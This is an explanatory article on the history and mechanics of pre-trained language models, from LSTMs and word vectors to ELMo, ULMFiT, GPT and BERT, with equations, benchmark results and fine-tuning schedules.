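# Pre-trained language models and the practice of downloading and fine-tuning them

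## Language models and transfer learning before 2018

A pre-trained language model is a neural network, already trained to predict words in a large body of text, that other people adapt to their own tasks, such as sorting customer complaints or answering questions about a document. Many developers publish the trained network as a file. Someone who needs a text classifier can download that file, train it a little further on a few thousand examples and have a working system. Four systems released in 2018, ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT, made this the usual practice within about two years. Before then, developers built a separate system for each language task and trained nearly all of it from scratch.

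### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It runs in stages called layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. The adjustable numbers in the calculation are the network's weights, and they hold everything it has learned. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count weights among a model's "parameters" and give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

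Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. The training program runs an example through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the output and the right answer. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step that way. The size of the step is called the learning rate. A full training run repeats this process, called gradient descent, many thousands of times.

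In labelled text, a person has attached the right answers by hand, for instance by marking a film review as positive or negative. This work is slow and costly, so labelled collections tend to be small. A large network trained on a small collection often overfits, meaning it does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Unlabelled text requires no such work, and there is an enormous amount of it.

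A language model can learn from unlabelled text because its task is to predict the words themselves. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the textbook's example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. It is about 0.8 if that word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that", and gradient descent makes a larger correction when the loss is larger. The term "language model" also covers models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is split into 27.

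Around 2017 the usual network for text was a recurrent one. It takes in one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it recalculates at each step:

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current token in numerical form, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, U and W are weights, and g is a fixed function that keeps the calculation from reducing to plain multiplication. The summary can in principle carry information from the first word, but in practice that information fades. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full." To predict "were", the network must retain the plural "flights" even though the singular "airline" is nearer. Training adds to the problem because repeated multiplication shrinks the correction signal as it travels back along the sentence.

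The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network built to lessen this problem. It adds a second running list, the context, and controls it with gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old context remains, from almost none where it is near 0 to almost all where it is near 1. The add gate iₜ controls how much of the new material gₜ enters the context, and a third gate controls how much of the context reaches the hidden state. The network learns the weights that determine all three gates during training.

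The transformer, a design from 2017, takes in a whole sequence at once, while a recurrent network processes one token at a time (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020, *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*). It therefore needs no running summary. Its central step is attention. For each token, the network computes a score against every other token it may use, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them as weights to average those tokens' vectors. The position of "were" can thus draw directly on "flights", with no intermediate states between them. Min, Ross and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, credit attention with capturing long-range links without the heavy recurrent computation of an LSTM. GPT and BERT are transformers, while ELMo, ULMFiT and the earlier work described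 below used LSTMs.

### Word vectors and what they leave out

A network calculates with numbers, so every word needs a numerical form. Around 2017 this was nearly always a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers for each word. The numbers come from unlabelled text and rely on an old observation in linguistics that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with raw counts from Wikipedia, where "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, "strawberry" 60 times and "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and never near "strawberry". Two methods, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), use this kind of evidence to produce short vectors that are similar for words with similar meanings.

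Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher and co-author of ULMFiT, described the standard approach to natural language processing (NLP) before 2018 in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018). Developers already reused pre-trained parameters, but only in the first layer of a network, where they put ready-made word vectors. They trained the layers above it from scratch on the task's own labelled data. Ruder reports that the vectors improved results by two or three percentage points on most tasks with little data.

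Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, even if the word has several senses. "Mouse" has the same vector in "the mouse ran under the stove" as in "the mouse needs a new battery", and that vector reflects the contexts of both senses. The layers above the word vectors have to separate the senses using only the task's labelled examples, and they must learn from the same examples how word order, negation and grammar change what a sentence means. Ruder compares word vectors to a vision system that starts out able to detect only edges.

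### The precedent in computer vision

Computer vision researchers adopted transfer learning some years before it became common in language processing. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, appeared in 2009 and was later used for a recurring image recognition competition. In 2012 a deep neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the competition by a wide margin. Researchers then found that the weights of networks trained for the competition were also a good starting point for different image tasks, including outlining objects and estimating human poses.

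Transfer learning uses what a model learned on one task to do better on another. The first, compute-intensive stage is pre-training, and the task the user cares about is the downstream task. There are two main ways to apply a pre-trained model to a downstream task. In feature extraction, the pre-trained weights stay fixed, and a new, separately trained network takes the old network's internal vectors as input. In fine-tuning, training continues on the downstream data, often at a low learning rate, and changes some or all of the pre-trained weights.

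By 2017, downloading pre-trained models and fine-tuning them were both common in computer vision. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, called ImageNet networks the "de facto initialization" for more complex models, and Ruder wrote a year later that people in the field considered it foolhardy not to use them. These networks transfer well partly because their lower layers respond to edges and their higher layers to patterns, parts and whole objects, and most image tasks need edges and patterns. Ruder conceded that, beyond this, nobody understood very well why ImageNet transferred as well as it did.

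### The benchmarks

Claims about transfer in language rest on shared test sets, and four of these matter most for what follows.

- IMDb holds film reviews, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, and asks whether each is positive or negative; a further 50,000 come without labels.
- SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the system must mark the stretch of text that contains the answer.
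- MNLI gives pairs of sentences, about 393,000 of them for training, and asks whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
- GLUE combines nine data sets, MNLI among them, into a single averaged score for general language understanding.

### Early attempts in language

Min and colleagues give three reasons why pre-training reached language later than vision. Deep networks came to language later, a suitable pre-training task was hard to choose, and, most important in their view, language needed much larger models and text collections before the method worked well. The attempts made between 2015 and 2017, each partly successful, fit this explanation fairly well.

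Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, came closest to the later practice. Working at Google, they pre-trained LSTMs on unlabelled text, either as language models or as "sequence autoencoders", which read a document into a single vector and then reproduce the document from it. They copied the resulting weights into a classifier and fine-tuned all of them. On IMDb, an LSTM trained from scratch got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong, and one that started from word2vec vectors got 10.0% wrong. The autoencoder version got 7.24% wrong, slightly better than the previous record of 7.42%. The language-model version also beat both baselines, though the paper gives its error as 7.64% in the results table and 8.98% in the text. Pre-training also made the networks easier to train, since enlarging an LSTM without it could make training on these long reviews fail.

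Dai and Le's second sentiment test showed how much unlabelled text pre-training could require. The Rotten Tomatoes set has only 10,662 short reviews, and the networks overfitted it badly. Pre-training on those same reviews did not help. The error was 20.3% with no pre-training, 20.3% with the autoencoder and 21.7% with the language model. When Dai and Le added the unlabelled IMDb reviews to the autoencoder's pre-training, the error fell to 18.6%, and with 7.9 million Amazon film reviews it fell to 16.7%. A rival method had reached 14.6%, but it used some 215,000 extra labelled phrases, and unlabelled reviews are much cheaper to obtain than hand-labelled data. Still, their best result took millions of documents of the same kind as the test data, and a developer with a few thousand legal contracts or medical notes would seldom have millions more. Dai and Le also did not try one pre-trained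 network across all their tasks, so the experiments could not show whether a general-purpose model was possible.

Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) reported more discouraging results in *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?* They trained a network on one large labelled task, moved its weights to a smaller task and fine-tuned. This improved accuracy when the two tasks were of the same kind. Training first on 550,000 film-review samples (a much larger set than the usual IMDb benchmark) raised accuracy on a small sentiment task from 75.1% to 81.4%, and transfer between two sentence-inference tasks raised it from 70.9% to 76.3%. Transfer between different kinds of task gave no gain. Accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.4% when a network trained on film reviews was fine-tuned to sort questions by type, and from 69.0% to 68.8% when one trained on inference was fine-tuned to spot paraphrases.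 Both differences are within the spread of the baseline runs.

Mou and colleagues also tried keeping the transferred layers fixed, which is a stricter test of what those layers contain. Accuracy dropped to 55.6% on classifying question types. On detecting paraphrases it was 66.4%, slightly below the score from always giving the more common answer. Only the word vectors helped somewhat across dissimilar tasks. The group then reread an influential 2008 study by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, which researchers had seen as encouraging for transfer, and found that nearly all of the improvement there also came from word vectors.

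Mou and colleagues concluded that transfer depends on how similar two tasks are in meaning, much more so in language than in vision. This is convincing for their set-up, since it held for two kinds of network and in two separate groups of tasks. But they tested only small networks, with layers of 100 units, and the source task was always labelled classification. A network can sort film reviews into two categories while discarding most of what a sentence says, so it is not very surprising that little remained that was useful for other tasks. They stated that they were studying supervised pre-training, and their results don't show what a more demanding source task would do.

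McCann and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, chose such a task. To translate a sentence, a system has to preserve nearly everything in it. They trained an English-to-German translation system and kept only its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, which in this case was a two-layer LSTM running over the words in both directions. For each word the encoder outputs a vector that depends on the whole sentence, so "mouse" no longer looks the same everywhere. They named these outputs context vectors, or CoVe, and joined each one to the word's ordinary GloVe vector:

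w̃ = [GloVe(w); CoVe(w)]

The encoder's weights stayed fixed, which makes this feature extraction. On top sat a fairly elaborate network, trained from scratch for each task. With the encoder that had seen the most translation data, about 7 million sentence pairs, McCann and colleagues obtained these validation scores, in percent:

| Task | Random word vectors | GloVe | GloVe and CoVe |
|---|---|---|---|
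| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 84.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| Sentiment of reviews (IMDb) | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Question type (TREC-6) | 88.9 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 82.3 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Question answering (SQuAD, F1) | 65.4 | 76.0 | 79.5 |

(F1 measures the overlap between the words of the system's answer and those of the correct one.)

One encoder helped on every task, including several that have little to do with translation or with each other. Mou and colleagues had failed to get this result. Most of the gains are small, however. Going from random vectors to GloVe helped more than going from GloVe to CoVe in every row, and the last 0.2 points on SNLI could easily be chance. McCann and colleagues' best model reached 91.8% on the IMDb test set, a point below the 92.8% they list for Dai and Le's fine-tuned network from two years before. More translation data generally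 gave better vectors, which was promising, but translated sentence pairs are far scarcer than plain text.

### Ruder's case for language modelling

ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT, all built on language models, had appeared by the summer of 2018, and Ruder used their results to argue that language modelling could do for text what ImageNet had done for images. He had co-developed ULMFiT, but much of his argument did not depend on it. He reasoned that a source task should have millions of examples and be representative of the problems in its field. Question answering had about 100,000 examples and sentence inference 570,000. Translation had more, with some 40 million sentence pairs for English and French, but only for popular language pairs. Labelled data also reflected the habits of the people who wrote it. In one inference dataset, a program given only the second sentence of each pair could classify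 about 67% of the pairs correctly from its wording.

Language modelling has no such limit on data, because it can use any text in any written language. Ruder argued that it is also representative, using the example "The service was poor, but the food was". To give "delicious" a high probability, a model has to capture that the next word can be an adjective, that the adjective should suit food, and that "but" signals a contrast with "poor". Predicting the next word well across enough text therefore requires grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world. He also sketched a theory in which a language model in effect learns one classification task for each word in its vocabulary. Earlier work on multi-task learning had suggested that what works for a large number of tasks is likely to work for new ones from the same domain.

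Ruder also acknowledged that word prediction is only a proxy for understanding, that text leaves much common sense unstated, and that a single model might be poorly suited to tasks such as tracking the characters in a story. He still thought it very likely that within a year practitioners would "download pretrained language models rather than pretrained word embeddings". He could not yet say how best to use the downloaded weights. ELMo kept them fixed and extracted features, while ULMFiT fine-tuned the whole network.

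## How ELMo and ULMFiT reuse a language model

ELMo and ULMFiT both start with an LSTM language model. ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) adds the model's internal vectors to an existing system for a task. ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning) turns the language model itself into the system that performs the task.

### ELMo's two language models

ELMo came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained a pair of language models that run in opposite directions. The forward model goes through a sentence from the left and predicts each token from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole sentence:

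p(t₁, …, t_N) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁)

The backward model goes from the right and predicts each token from the ones after it. Training adjusts both models at once to make this sum over all positions k as large as possible:

Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N) ]

Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the usual loss in both directions together. The two models share the weights that turn a token into a vector and the weights that turn a vector into word probabilities, but each has its own LSTM in between. The separation matters because a network with the whole sentence as input could copy the word it was supposed to predict.

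At "mouse" in the earlier example "the mouse needs a new battery", the forward LSTM has processed "the mouse", and the backward LSTM has processed everything from "battery" back to "mouse". Joining the two outputs end to end gives a vector for "mouse" that depends on the word "battery".

Each direction has two LSTM layers of 4,096 units, whose outputs the network compresses to 512 numbers. The bottom layer builds a vector for each word from its letters, using 2,048 filters that respond to short runs of characters. ELMo can therefore produce a vector for a misspelling or a surname that never appeared in its training text. Peters and colleagues trained both directions for ten epochs (full passes) on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 30 million sentences.

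The trained models had an average perplexity of 39.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 39.7 means that the predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice among 40 words. An earlier forward-only model had reached 30.0. Peters and colleagues halved that model's dimensions to limit the computation needed by people who would run ELMo inside their own systems. Of the versions offered for download by AllenNLP, the institute's language software project, the original has 93.6 million parameters and the smallest has 13.6 million.

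### The mix of layers

For every token, the network produces three layers of vectors. The lowest, h₀, comes from the letters alone. The other two, h₁ and h₂, come from the two LSTM layers, with the forward and backward halves joined. CoVe had passed only its top layer on to the task model. ELMo passes on a weighted mix of all three:

ELMoₖ = γ (s₀ hₖ,₀ + s₁ hₖ,₁ + s₂ hₖ,₂)

The shares s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and add up to one. They come from three trainable numbers, w₀, w₁ and w₂, through the softmax function:

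sⱼ = exp(wⱼ) / (exp(w₀) + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂))

If all three w's are 0, each layer gets a third. If w₁ rises to 1 while the others stay at 0, the shares become roughly 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Training on the downstream task sets the w's, so a question-answering system and a sentiment classifier can draw on different layers of the same language model. This is useful because the layers hold somewhat different kinds of information about a word.

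The remaining number, γ, scales the whole vector. It matters because the language model's vectors and the task model's vectors have different distributions, and the mismatch can disrupt training. When Peters and colleagues left γ out of a version that used only the top layer, that version did worse on sentence inference than a model without ELMo, and training failed completely on the task of labelling who did what to whom.

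The ELMo paper also adds a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the loss in some cases. A large λ keeps the weights w near zero, so the mix of layers stays close to a plain average. This worked best on a fairly small dataset for finding names in news text. A small λ, such as 0.001, lets each layer's share of the mix vary.

### Adding ELMo to a task model

The developer begins with an existing model for the task. Most such models at the time had the same bottom end, a word vector xₖ for each token feeding a recurrent network. The developer runs each sentence through the language model, whose weights stay frozen, computes the mix and joins it to the word vector:

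[xₖ; ELMoₖ]

The recurrent network takes this longer vector as its input, and the rest of the design can stay the same. AllenNLP told users on its download page that in most cases they could replace GloVe or other word vectors with ELMo. For SQuAD and sentence inference, Peters and colleagues got better results by also joining a second mix, with its own shares, to the recurrent network's output. They suggested that this helped because both task models have attention layers above the recurrent network, and the second mix lets those layers use the language model's vectors directly.

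The models built on top of ELMo varied widely. The sentence-inference model had an LSTM, an attention layer to compare the two sentences, another LSTM and a step that condensed the result. The model for labelling who did what to whom stacked eight LSTM layers. The model for finding names had two LSTM layers, followed by a component that chose a consistent sequence of labels. Each design came from earlier research on its task, and developers still had to train its LSTM layers from scratch.

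Peters and colleagues kept the big network fixed because a task with little labelled data can support only a small trainable model, and freezing the big network lets the small model use its vectors.

In most of the ELMo experiments, however, the researchers had already changed the language model before freezing it. They trained it for one more epoch on the text of the task's training set, still predicting words and ignoring the labels. Perplexity fell from 72.1 to 16.8 on the sentence-inference data and from 158.2 to 52.0 on SQuAD's questions, both of which differ a good deal from the original training text. Task performance improved by 0.6 percentage points on sentence inference and almost not at all on sentiment. The published ELMo results thus combine feature extraction with a little fine-tuning, so the usual contrast with ULMFiT is a bit too simple. The AllenNLP software also has an option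 to update ELMo's own weights during task training.

### ULMFiT's three stages

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, objected that methods like ELMo still train the main task model from scratch. Jeremy Howard worked at fast.ai, which offers free deep-learning courses and software. He and Ruder thought Dai and Le were right to fine-tune a language model, and that the method had needed millions of in-domain documents only because nobody knew how to fine-tune well.

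They deliberately chose a plain network, an existing language model called AWD-LSTM, with word vectors of 400 numbers, three LSTM layers of 1,150 units and no attention. Its one refinement was carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting.

In the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word in WikiText-103, a set of 28,595 Wikipedia articles containing 103 million words. This stage takes the most computation, but one group can do it once and publish the weights. In *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018), an account for general readers, Howard and Ruder pointed out that the same method could work for any language with a Wikipedia, then 301 languages.

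The second stage continues training the model on word prediction, using text from the task. The reason, according to the fast.ai tutorial *Text transfer learning*, is that the English of Wikipedia differs from the English of film reviews. This stage needs no labels, so for IMDb the developer can use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well as the labelled ones. Words in the reviews that are missing from the Wikipedia vocabulary start with the average of the existing word vectors.

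The fast.ai documentation page *ULMFiT* records a complete run of this stage. Perplexity on held-out reviews fell from 53.8 after one epoch to 36.6 after ten more, and the eleven epochs took about 80 minutes. The code draws on all 100,000 IMDb reviews, including the text of the test reviews but not their labels. This is harmless when the goal is to classify a fixed set of documents, but it makes the test slightly easier than classifying reviews that arrive later.

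The third stage turns the language model into a classifier. The developer removes the part that outputs word probabilities and puts two small new layers in its place. A long review may reveal its verdict in a few words anywhere in the text, and the LSTM's final state may have lost them. Howard and Ruder therefore give the new layers three summaries of the top LSTM layer's states H = {h₁, …, h_T}:

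h_c = [h_T, maxpool(H), meanpool(H)]

The first part is the last state, the second is the largest value at each position in the vector over the whole document, and the third is the average at each position. Together they make 1,200 numbers, which the new layers reduce to 50 and then to one probability per category. For a choice between positive and negative, these layers add about 60,000 weights, the only ones in the classifier that start from random values.

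Documents can run to hundreds of words, so ULMFiT processes them in chunks and starts each chunk from the final state of the previous one. Howard and Ruder also trained a backward language model. ELMo trains its two directions jointly, but ULMFiT takes the forward and backward models through all three stages separately and averages the two classifiers' predictions.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The third stage risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task destroys what a network learned before. Gradient descent changes the weights only to lower the current loss, and a loss computed from a few thousand labelled reviews does not protect the general knowledge of English that the network gained from Wikipedia. The new layers add to the problem early in training, because their weights are still close to random and the corrections they pass down to the pre-trained layers are largely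 noise.

Howard and Ruder tracked the error on held-out examples during ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the layers at once. On IMDb the error was lowest after the first epoch and then rose. They attributed the rise to overfitting and the loss of pre-trained knowledge. An error curve can't distinguish between these causes, so it is weaker evidence of forgetting than of a problem with ordinary fine-tuning. With their own procedure, the error stayed level or kept falling until late in training. Fine-tuning too cautiously can also lead to overfitting, because a network that learns very slowly needs more passes over the same small labelled set.

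Their procedure combines three techniques. Two of them control the size of the training steps and apply in both the second and third stages.

Discriminative fine-tuning gives each layer its own learning rate. Lower layers tend to hold more general information, so they should change less. For layer l, the update at step t is

θˡₜ = θˡₜ₋₁ − ηˡ · ∇J

where θˡ stands for the layer's weights, ηˡ for its learning rate and ∇J for the slope of the loss with respect to those weights. The developer finds a suitable rate for the top layer by training that layer alone, and sets the others by the rule

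ηˡ⁻¹ = ηˡ / 2.6

Howard and Ruder offer no derivation of the 2.6 and report only that it worked well in their experiments.

Slanted triangular learning rates vary the step size over the course of training. The rate climbs quickly in a straight line, so that the weights soon reach a promising region, and then declines slowly while training refines them. With T steps in total, a fraction f of them spent climbing, and a peak rate R times the lowest rate, the schedule is

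cut = ⌊T · f⌋

p = t / cut, when t < cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut · (1/f − 1)), from then on

ηₜ = ηₘₐₓ · (1 + p · (R − 1)) / R

The quantity p rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, and the last line converts it into a learning rate. Howard and Ruder generally used f = 0.1, R = 32 and ηₘₐₓ = 0.01.

Suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, so cut is 100. At step 0, p is 0 and the rate is 0.01 / 32, or 0.0003125. At step 100, p is 1 and the rate peaks at 0.01. At step 550, p is 1 − 450/900 = 0.5 and the rate is 0.01 × 16.5 / 32, or about 0.0052. By step 1,000, the rate is back to 0.0003125.

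These are the rates for the top of the network. Fast.ai's code divides the classifier into five groups, and applying both rules to all five gives:

| Group | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier layers | 0.0003125 | 0.01 | 0.00516 |
| Third LSTM layer | 0.0001202 | 0.00385 | 0.00198 |
| Second LSTM layer | 0.0000462 | 0.00148 | 0.00076 |
| First LSTM layer | 0.0000178 | 0.00057 | 0.00029 |
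| Word vectors | 0.0000068 | 0.00022 | 0.00011 |

At any given step, the learning rate for the word vectors is about 46 times smaller than the rate for the new layers, so a gradient of the same size changes the word vectors that much less.

Gradual unfreezing, which is used only in the third stage, delays training the lower layers. The developer first trains the top of the network for one epoch with everything below it frozen, then unfreezes the next layer down and trains for another epoch. This repeats until the whole network is training, which then continues until the error stops improving. By the time the lower layers start to change, the new layers are no longer random. An earlier method called chain-thaw also trained a network in stages, but only one layer at a time, whereas gradual unfreezing continues to train the layers it has already unfrozen.

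The fast.ai documentation applies a slightly modified version to IMDb. It trains the top group for one epoch, the top two groups for one, the top three for one and then all five for two. It also lowers the peak learning rate at each change, from 0.05 to 0.025, 0.0125 and finally 0.0025. It uses a later schedule similar to the slanted triangle. The five epochs took about seven minutes in total, so training the classifier is quick once the language model has adapted to the reviews.

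The three techniques were also useful beyond LSTMs. *Turkish Text Classification* (2021) describes using all three to fine-tune a BERT model for Turkish, with a starting learning rate of 0.00004, which is 1/250 of Howard and Ruder's usual peak. *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models* (2020) used the same techniques on legal documents and unfroze the layers in cycles of several epochs each.

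### What the developer still has to build

Peters, who worked on ELMo, and Ruder, who worked on ULMFiT, later compared feature extraction with fine-tuning in *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019). They note that feature extraction requires a task-specific architecture, while fine-tuning requires a task-specific output layer. An ELMo user with a new problem must therefore find or design a network for it and train that network on labelled data. A ULMFiT user keeps the same three-layer LSTM from pre-training on Wikipedia through to the finished classifier. Howard and Ruder used it, with nearly the same settings, to sort single questions into six types and to classify film reviews several paragraphs long.

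ELMo lets a developer keep a task model that already works well. Because the language model is frozen, the developer needs to compute its vectors for a given text only once. Several tasks can also share one copy of the network, unless someone has first tuned it to one task's text. Fine-tuning with ULMFiT produces a separate, complete set of weights for each task.

In the same comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned ELMo, which was difficult at first. The best runs used ULMFiT's learning-rate techniques and sometimes gradual unfreezing. For tasks that compare two sentences, an output layer on top of the LSTM was not enough, and the researchers had to add an attention step between the sentences. Without it, accuracy on one inference set dropped from 83.8% to 70.9%. ULMFiT is therefore less universal than its name suggests. Howard and Ruder had tested it only on classifying single texts,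 and they acknowledged that sentence inference and question answering might require new ways to pre-train and fine-tune.

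## How GPT and BERT are pre-trained and fine-tuned

GPT and BERT follow ULMFiT's basic plan but replace the LSTM with a transformer. Both also handle tasks with two or more pieces of text, such as sentence inference and question answering, which Howard and Ruder had left for later work. For nearly every task, the developer adds one small output layer and keeps the rest of the architecture as it is.

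### GPT's pre-training

OpenAI released GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) in June 2018. The network that Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, describe has the same objective as the forward half of ELMo, here written for a token uᵢ and the k tokens before it:

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

The network computes these probabilities in three steps:

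h₀ = U Wₑ + Wₚ

hₗ = block(hₗ₋₁), for l = 1 to 12

P(u) = softmax(h₁₂ Wₑᵀ)

The first line looks up each token's vector in the table Wₑ and adds a vector from Wₚ for its position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. The second line passes the result through 12 layers, called blocks, which have the same structure but different weights. Each block applies attention and then passes each position's vector through a small network. The third line scores the final vector against every token's vector in Wₑ and turns the scores into probabilities.

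In each block, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A transformer with this restriction is called a decoder. It can generate text because a program can append the predicted token to the input and run the network again. Each of GPT's vectors has 768 numbers, and each block has 12 attention "heads", which calculate attention in parallel with different weights.

Radford and colleagues trained GPT on BooksCorpus, more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. ELMo's training text was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph relates to the next. GPT trained on unbroken passages of 512 tokens and went through the books 100 times, which took a month on eight graphics processors (GPUs). OpenAI published the weights so that others could skip this training.

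### GPT's fine-tuning

For a classification task, the developer runs the text x₁, …, xₘ through the network and takes the last block's vector for the final token, hₘ. Only the final position has access to the whole text. One new layer, W_y, turns this vector into a probability for each label y:

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) = softmax(hₘ W_y)

Fine-tuning maximises L₂, the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct labels. Radford and colleagues also kept the network predicting words in the task's own text, at half weight:

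L₃ = L₂ + λ L₁, with λ = 0.5

Radford and colleagues reported that the extra term made training faster and helped the model on new examples, but in their own test the average score over eight tasks was 74.7 with the term and 75.0 without it. The term raised accuracy on MNLI from 81.1% to 81.8%, while the score on a much smaller test of grammatical judgement fell from 47.9 to 45.4. They concluded that the term helps on larger datasets but not on smaller ones, although RTE, an inference set with only about 2,500 examples, also improved. BERT's fine-tuning doesn't use the term.

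Pre-training had used continuous text, so tasks with several parts needed a different format. Earlier systems would have added a task-specific network at this point. GPT's developers instead rewrote each input as a single sequence, with new tokens to mark its start, its end and the boundary between parts:

| Task | Sequence given to GPT | What happens to the final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying one text | start, text, end | Goes to the output layer |
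| Entailment | start, premise, boundary, hypothesis, end | Goes to the output layer |
| Similarity of two sentences | Both orders, as two sequences | The two vectors are added, then go to the output layer |
| Multiple choice | Context and question, boundary, one answer; one sequence per answer | Gives one score per answer, and softmax compares the scores |

OpenAI's announcement includes a multiple-choice question about why a man broke his toe. The two possible answers are that he got a hole in his sock and that he dropped a hammer on his foot. GPT processes the question once with each answer and selects the answer with the higher score.

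Joining the parts of an input into one sequence removes much of the need for task-specific design. When researchers fine-tuned ELMo on sentence pairs, they had to add an attention step between the two sentences. In GPT, every block already lets the words of the hypothesis attend to the premise. The words of the premise can't attend to the hypothesis, however, because the premise comes first.

A three-way entailment task adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights in the output layer and another 2,304 for the three new tokens. Radford and colleagues trained the whole network at once for three epochs, usually with a peak learning rate of 0.0000625 and 32 examples per update. They did not use ULMFiT's separate learning rates for each layer or its gradual unfreezing, though OpenAI thought such techniques would probably improve the results.

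### Why an ordinary language model cannot look both ways

*Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) illustrates the limits of left-to-right prediction with the sentence "I accessed the bank account". GPT's vector for "bank" reflects "I accessed the" but not "account", which shows what kind of bank is meant.

Removing the restriction, so that every position can draw on every other, would ruin the prediction task. Even if the network's designers block the position predicting "bank" from using its own token, the vector at "account" takes in information from "bank" in the first layer. In the second layer, the position predicting "bank" takes in the vector at "account", which now contains the answer. A network with two or more layers can therefore learn to copy the word through its neighbours.

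In the lecture slides *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, Devlin gives another reason why language models had processed text in one direction. When a model predicts words in order, their probabilities multiply to give a proper probability for the whole sentence. This matters for generating text, but a developer who only wants good vectors for classification can do without it.

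ELMo prevents copying by training a forward and a backward network separately. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, object that this takes twice as much computation as a single two-way model, and that no layer can use the context on both sides of a word at once. It is also awkward for question answering, because if the question comes before the passage, the backward network processes the passage without any information about the question.

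### Masked language modelling

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Google released in October 2018, is pre-trained to predict hidden words. A program chooses 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask token, and the network predicts the originals. In "the man went to the store to buy a gallon of milk", the program might hide "store" and "gallon". The network can use "of milk" to work out "gallon", but it can't copy the answer because it is no longer in the input. Teachers and psychologists had long used similar fill-in-the-gap exercises, known as cloze tests.

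If M is the set of chosen positions and x̃ is the altered text, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M

BERT is an encoder because every position can attend to every other position in all layers. Its pre-training loss is computed only on the 15% of tokens it has to predict, and the other 85% serve as context.

The mask token creates a difficulty of its own, since it never appears in the texts that a developer later uses for fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues therefore masked only 80% of the chosen tokens. They replaced 10% with random tokens and left 10% unchanged. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the average numbers are as follows, with the paper's example "my dog is hairy" and "hairy" as the chosen word:

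| Treatment | Calculation | Tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and masked | 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.8 | 120 | my dog is MASK |
| Chosen and replaced at random | 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.1 | 15 | my dog is apple |
| Chosen and left unchanged | 1,000 × 0.15 × 0.1 | 15 | my dog is hairy |
| Not chosen | 1,000 × 0.85 | 850 | – |

The network must predict the original token at all 150 chosen positions. The input doesn't show which ordinary-looking words are random replacements, so training pushes the network to build a useful, context-dependent vector for every token. The random replacements affect only 1.5% of the text, too little to do much harm.

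The 80/10/10 rule made little difference to fine-tuning. When Devlin and colleagues masked all the chosen tokens instead, accuracy on MNLI was 84.3%, against 84.2% with the rule. The rule mattered more when they froze BERT, which kept it from adjusting to text without masks, and used its vectors as features for finding names. In that test, masking all the chosen tokens lowered the score from 94.9 to 94.0.

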